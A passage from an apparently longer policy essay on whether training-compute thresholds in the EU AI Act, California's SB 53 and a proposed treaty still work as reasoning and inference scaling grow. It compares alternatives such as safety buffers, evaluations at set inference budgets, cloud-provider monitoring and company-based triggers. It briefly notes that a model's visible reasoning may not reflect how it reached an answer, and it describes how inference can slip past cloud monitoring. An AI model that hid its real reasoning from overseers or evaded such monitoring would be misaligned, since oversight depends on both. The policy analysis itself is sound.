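The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The criteria include the number of parameters, the size of the data set and the kinds of input and output, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss in *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations*. The relevant annex of the Act also lists benchmark results, autonomy, the tools a model can use and the number of users. These criteria could cover a small model with a strong scaffold.

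However, the Commission says that the standard for high-impact capabilities will change as the most advanced models improve. A model below the compute threshold that catches up with the best models of two years ago may therefore fall short of the standard, even if those older models already had the ability that worried legislators. This makes the test better suited to supervising whichever models are strongest now than to addressing a danger that begins at a fixed level of ability.

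SB 53 includes no comparable power to add a model based on its capabilities. The act excludes developers below its compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP, whatever their revenue, and applies its heavier duties only to developers above the threshold with annual revenue of more than $500 million.

### A separate limit on post-training

The MIRI governance team's proposed treaty sets a separate limit for post-training. It aims to halt the development of superintelligence until developers can build it safely, so it is far stricter than the European or American laws. According to Ruiloba Portilla, it would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require declaration, approval and oversight for runs above 10^22 FLOP. It would also ban post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP.

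A separate limit on post-training makes sense in a treaty that halts large pre-training runs, because developers could still train existing large models further. If the model in the accounting example existed before the treaty, its developer could use only 1.25% as much compute for a post-training run as for pre-training. A run that used 10% as much would be at eight times the limit.

The limit would affect real projects unevenly. Thomson Reuters used more than four times the permitted compute to improve a model mainly at professional work. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took about 2 × 10^22 FLOP by the token-based estimate, so it would have needed approval but stayed within the limit. If officials instead multiplied the pre-training FLOP by its 3.75% share of chip time, they would get 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, slightly over the limit. Fine-tuning DeepSeek's largest Qwen student took at most 2.5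 × 10^21 FLOP and would not have required a declaration.

The best argument against this limit is that the size of the improvement depends more on how a developer uses compute than on how much it uses. The treaty would also have to define where pre-training ends. Otherwise, a developer could mix reasoning exercises into pre-training, where the limit is ten times higher. None of the three limits covers inference by users. Ruiloba Portilla thinks the thresholds are still useful because inference eventually stops helping, but says they should account for the improvement it brings before then.

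### Lower thresholds and safety margins

The obvious response to larger gains is to lower the threshold. The European Commission can change the EU threshold or add benchmarks through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, without rewriting the AI Act. If reasoning training and heavy use of inference each improve a model as much as a tenfold increase in training compute, a regulator might lower the threshold from 10^25 to 10^23.

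But the Commission already uses 10^23 FLOP to decide whether a model is general-purpose. Lowering the systemic-risk threshold to the same figure would presume systemic risk in nearly every general-purpose model. At Heim and Koessler's prices, a training run of that size costs about $70,000, so the threshold would no longer exclude universities and start-ups. It would also apply the full margin to abilities that reasoning and extra inference hardly improve.

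In the GovAI report, Ord considers a compromise with two thresholds. The rules would cover models with more than 10^26 FLOP of pre-training, and models with more than, for example, 10^24 FLOP if post-training had prepared them for heavy use of inference. He notes that this would add complexity and blur the clear line that makes present rules effective. A more practical problem is that developers now train most leading models to reason, so the lower threshold would apply to almost all of them and the upper one would soon make little difference.

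Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer" based on measured abilities. Protective measures would start before a model reached the level that experts consider dangerous. If a model becomes dangerous at a score of 60 on some test, and the known enhancements add up to 20 points, the developer would introduce safeguards at 40. This buffer is better than a margin in FLOP because a regulator can set it separately for each ability.

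The right size for the buffer is hard to choose. In the survey by Davidson and colleagues, the gains ranged from nothing to the equivalent of thousands of times more training compute, and they say it is unclear how far different enhancements add up. A buffer large enough for the biggest gains would restrict many harmless models, while one based on typical gains would be too small in the cases that matter most. The problem is worst for open-weight models. When someone discovers a better scaffold, developers can add safeguards to a model on their own servers, but they can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, so the buffer for open-weight models has to cover enhancements that haven't been invented yet.

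### Evaluations at stated inference budgets

A safety test at one inference budget may miss what a model can do with a larger one. *The Inference Gap*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that such tests become outdated as users give models more time to reason, and that developers can combine a training run below the threshold with extra inference to reach frontier-level abilities without the stricter scrutiny that applies above it. It recommends evaluations that take the inference budget into account, and records of the model's reasoning in regulated uses.

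One weakness of the second recommendation, which the paper concedes, is that a model's visible reasoning doesn't always match how it reached its answer. The first recommendation is more promising, and Europe has partly adopted it. According to GovAI, the Code of Practice for general-purpose models requires developers to account for inference compute. But these requirements apply to the most advanced models, so they don't help with a model that regulators never selected for testing.

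To choose the budget, Goemans and colleagues recommend starting from a realistic attacker and asking what abilities "an actor with given resources" could draw out of a model in a given time. This replaces an open-ended search for the model's limits with a question that testers can answer. The results go out of date as inference prices fall. If they fall 5- to 10-fold a year, the same sum buys 25 to 100 times as much inference two years later.

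The strongest objection is cost. An attacker can spend $10,000 on one target, but an evaluator who spends that much on each of 100 tasks needs $1 million to test a single model. Evaluators could instead run smaller budgets and extrapolate. That might have worked for AISI's cyber tasks, where success rose steadily up to 50 million tokens, but it would be less reliable where scores level off. Publishing scores at several budgets would at least show whether a model was still improving when the test ended. This takes little extra work if the evaluator already records the score at each stage.

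### Rules for systems and cloud providers

Goemans and colleagues want rules that also apply to people who build on models and companies that rent out computers. Most of the researchers work at Google DeepMind, which has an interest in sharing responsibility, but they don't suggest replacing model developers' duties.

Under system governance, a company that builds a much more capable product on someone else's model would share responsibility for testing it. Goemans and colleagues think this matters most for coding, cybersecurity and AI research. The division of work is sensible because the company that builds a scaffold knows it best. The objection is that regulators would have to find the few important systems among a great many ordinary ones. Once a scaffold's design is public, anyone can copy it, and there may be no company left to regulate.

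The same paper describes three ways cloud providers could look for misuse: checking who their customers are, searching some of their activity for dangerous content, and watching for unusual patterns of computation. Goemans and colleagues think these would work best in combination. For example, a burst of inference might justify a closer look if software had also flagged dangerous content, unless the activity fitted a verified customer's known business. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge serious legal and technical obstacles, especially privacy.

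Unusual computation may be the hardest of these signs to detect. In the comparison at the end of the previous section, ten thousand answers from the smaller model took about three weeks on a single Nvidia A100, which wouldn't stand out in a large data centre. A user with public weights could also buy the chip and avoid the cloud. Cloud monitoring is therefore more promising against an attacker who needs thousands of chips than against one who needs a few good answers. GovAI also points out that inference can be spread across many locations, while a large training run usually can't, so checks on customers and data centres become less effective as inference becomes more important.

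Goemans and colleagues also recommend that developers follow public leaderboards and code repositories, and retest their models when someone finds a better enhancement. For agents that work together, they suggest limits on access and a way to identify each agent. They also support defences that don't depend on controlling AI, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. A supplier that refuses to make a dangerous sequence can stop an attacker no matter how much compute went into training the attacker's model.

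### Company-based triggers

A law could also select companies instead of models, for example by revenue or spending on AI research. Goemans and colleagues call this entity governance and credit the idea to Ball and Ramakrishnan. Entity governance covers a company's reporting channels, safety staff and decision-making, and stricter versions would require registration or a licence. A company might have to do an extra review before letting a model reason for much longer or giving it a new scaffold, even if the training compute hadn't changed.

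This approach deals well with cases like GPT-5, which probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI's duties wouldn't depend on which model was larger. It could also cover models a company uses only internally. Ord argues in the GovAI report that a developer could improve its best model substantially through inference during training without any outsider knowing, because the European rules require oversight only when the model is on the EU market. This is slightly overstated, since the European Commission may require notice before training ends if the developer plans to release the model, and it treats some internal uses as a release. But a model that never leaves the laboratory could still escape the rules, and Ord suggests requiring companies to disclose their current capabilities and near-term plans.

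The strongest objection to entity governance is that the most worrying model below a threshold may not belong to a large company. Goemans and colleagues say that entity governance struggles with open-weight models and with development spread across many small groups. A revenue test alone would cover Thomson Reuters but miss a small team that fine-tuned public weights for cyberattacks. Goemans and colleagues also warn that licences could protect established companies from competition, and that internal policies may become mere paperwork. California avoids covering unrelated large companies by requiring both compute and revenue for its heavier duties, but this means its revenue test adds no developers below the compute threshold. A law meant to cover capable developers below that threshold would have to apply to those that meet either test.

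### The case for keeping thresholds

Most of these proposals need some way to choose which models or companies to examine, and training compute is still the easiest to apply. Heim and Koessler proposed using the threshold as a first filter, followed by closer study to decide which safeguards a model needs. Mistakes in a first filter are acceptable if it catches most of the models that matter and somebody corrects the errors. The European system allows corrections in both directions, since providers can contest the presumption and the Commission can designate models below the threshold.

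The evidence also suggests that the strongest models usually come from large training runs. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, models with more training compute scored higher at every inference budget. Developers can apply most enhancements to large models as well as small ones, so a small model that matches last year's leader often remains behind this year's. GPT-5 is an important exception to this ordering, but a threshold still works as a filter when the two models that are out of order fall on the same side of it.

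Ord's conclusion became more cautious. Ruiloba Portilla quotes his earlier claim that inference scaling could "derail the current paradigm of AI governance via training compute thresholds". In the GovAI report of October 2025, Ord says that inference scaling complicates the use of thresholds and could undermine them, but doesn't necessarily mean abandoning them. He points out that heavily trained models also benefit from more inference compute, and that the techniques plateau. He still uses the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP performing like one trained with 10^27 FLOP, so he has mainly changed his view of how regulators should respond.

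The later version is easier to defend, because that example assumes inference compute can replace training compute over a much wider range than anyone has measured on most tasks. The earlier wording still fits one use of thresholds, where a government treats the number as a guarantee that every model below it is safe. A single model below the threshold with a dangerous skill would disprove that guarantee, however well compute predicts ability on average.

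Goemans and colleagues consider a similar objection to their own argument, that the base model still limits what scaffolds and inference can achieve. They note that many of the most impressive systems, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier. They answer that more people gain access to dangerous abilities as ordinary models improve, even if only the largest models have the most advanced abilities. Both points can be true, and they call for different rules. A training-compute threshold works reasonably well for identifying the next model that can do something new, but much less well for identifying the many smaller models that can later do the same thing.

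A practical weakness of the European safeguard for those smaller models is that their developers have no duty to report when a new scaffold or training method makes a model much stronger. Developers above the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, but the Commission can designate a smaller model only if it or its scientific panel finds out about the improvement. The Commission could watch the public leaderboards that Goemans and colleagues recommend to developers, though these won't show results that a company keeps private.
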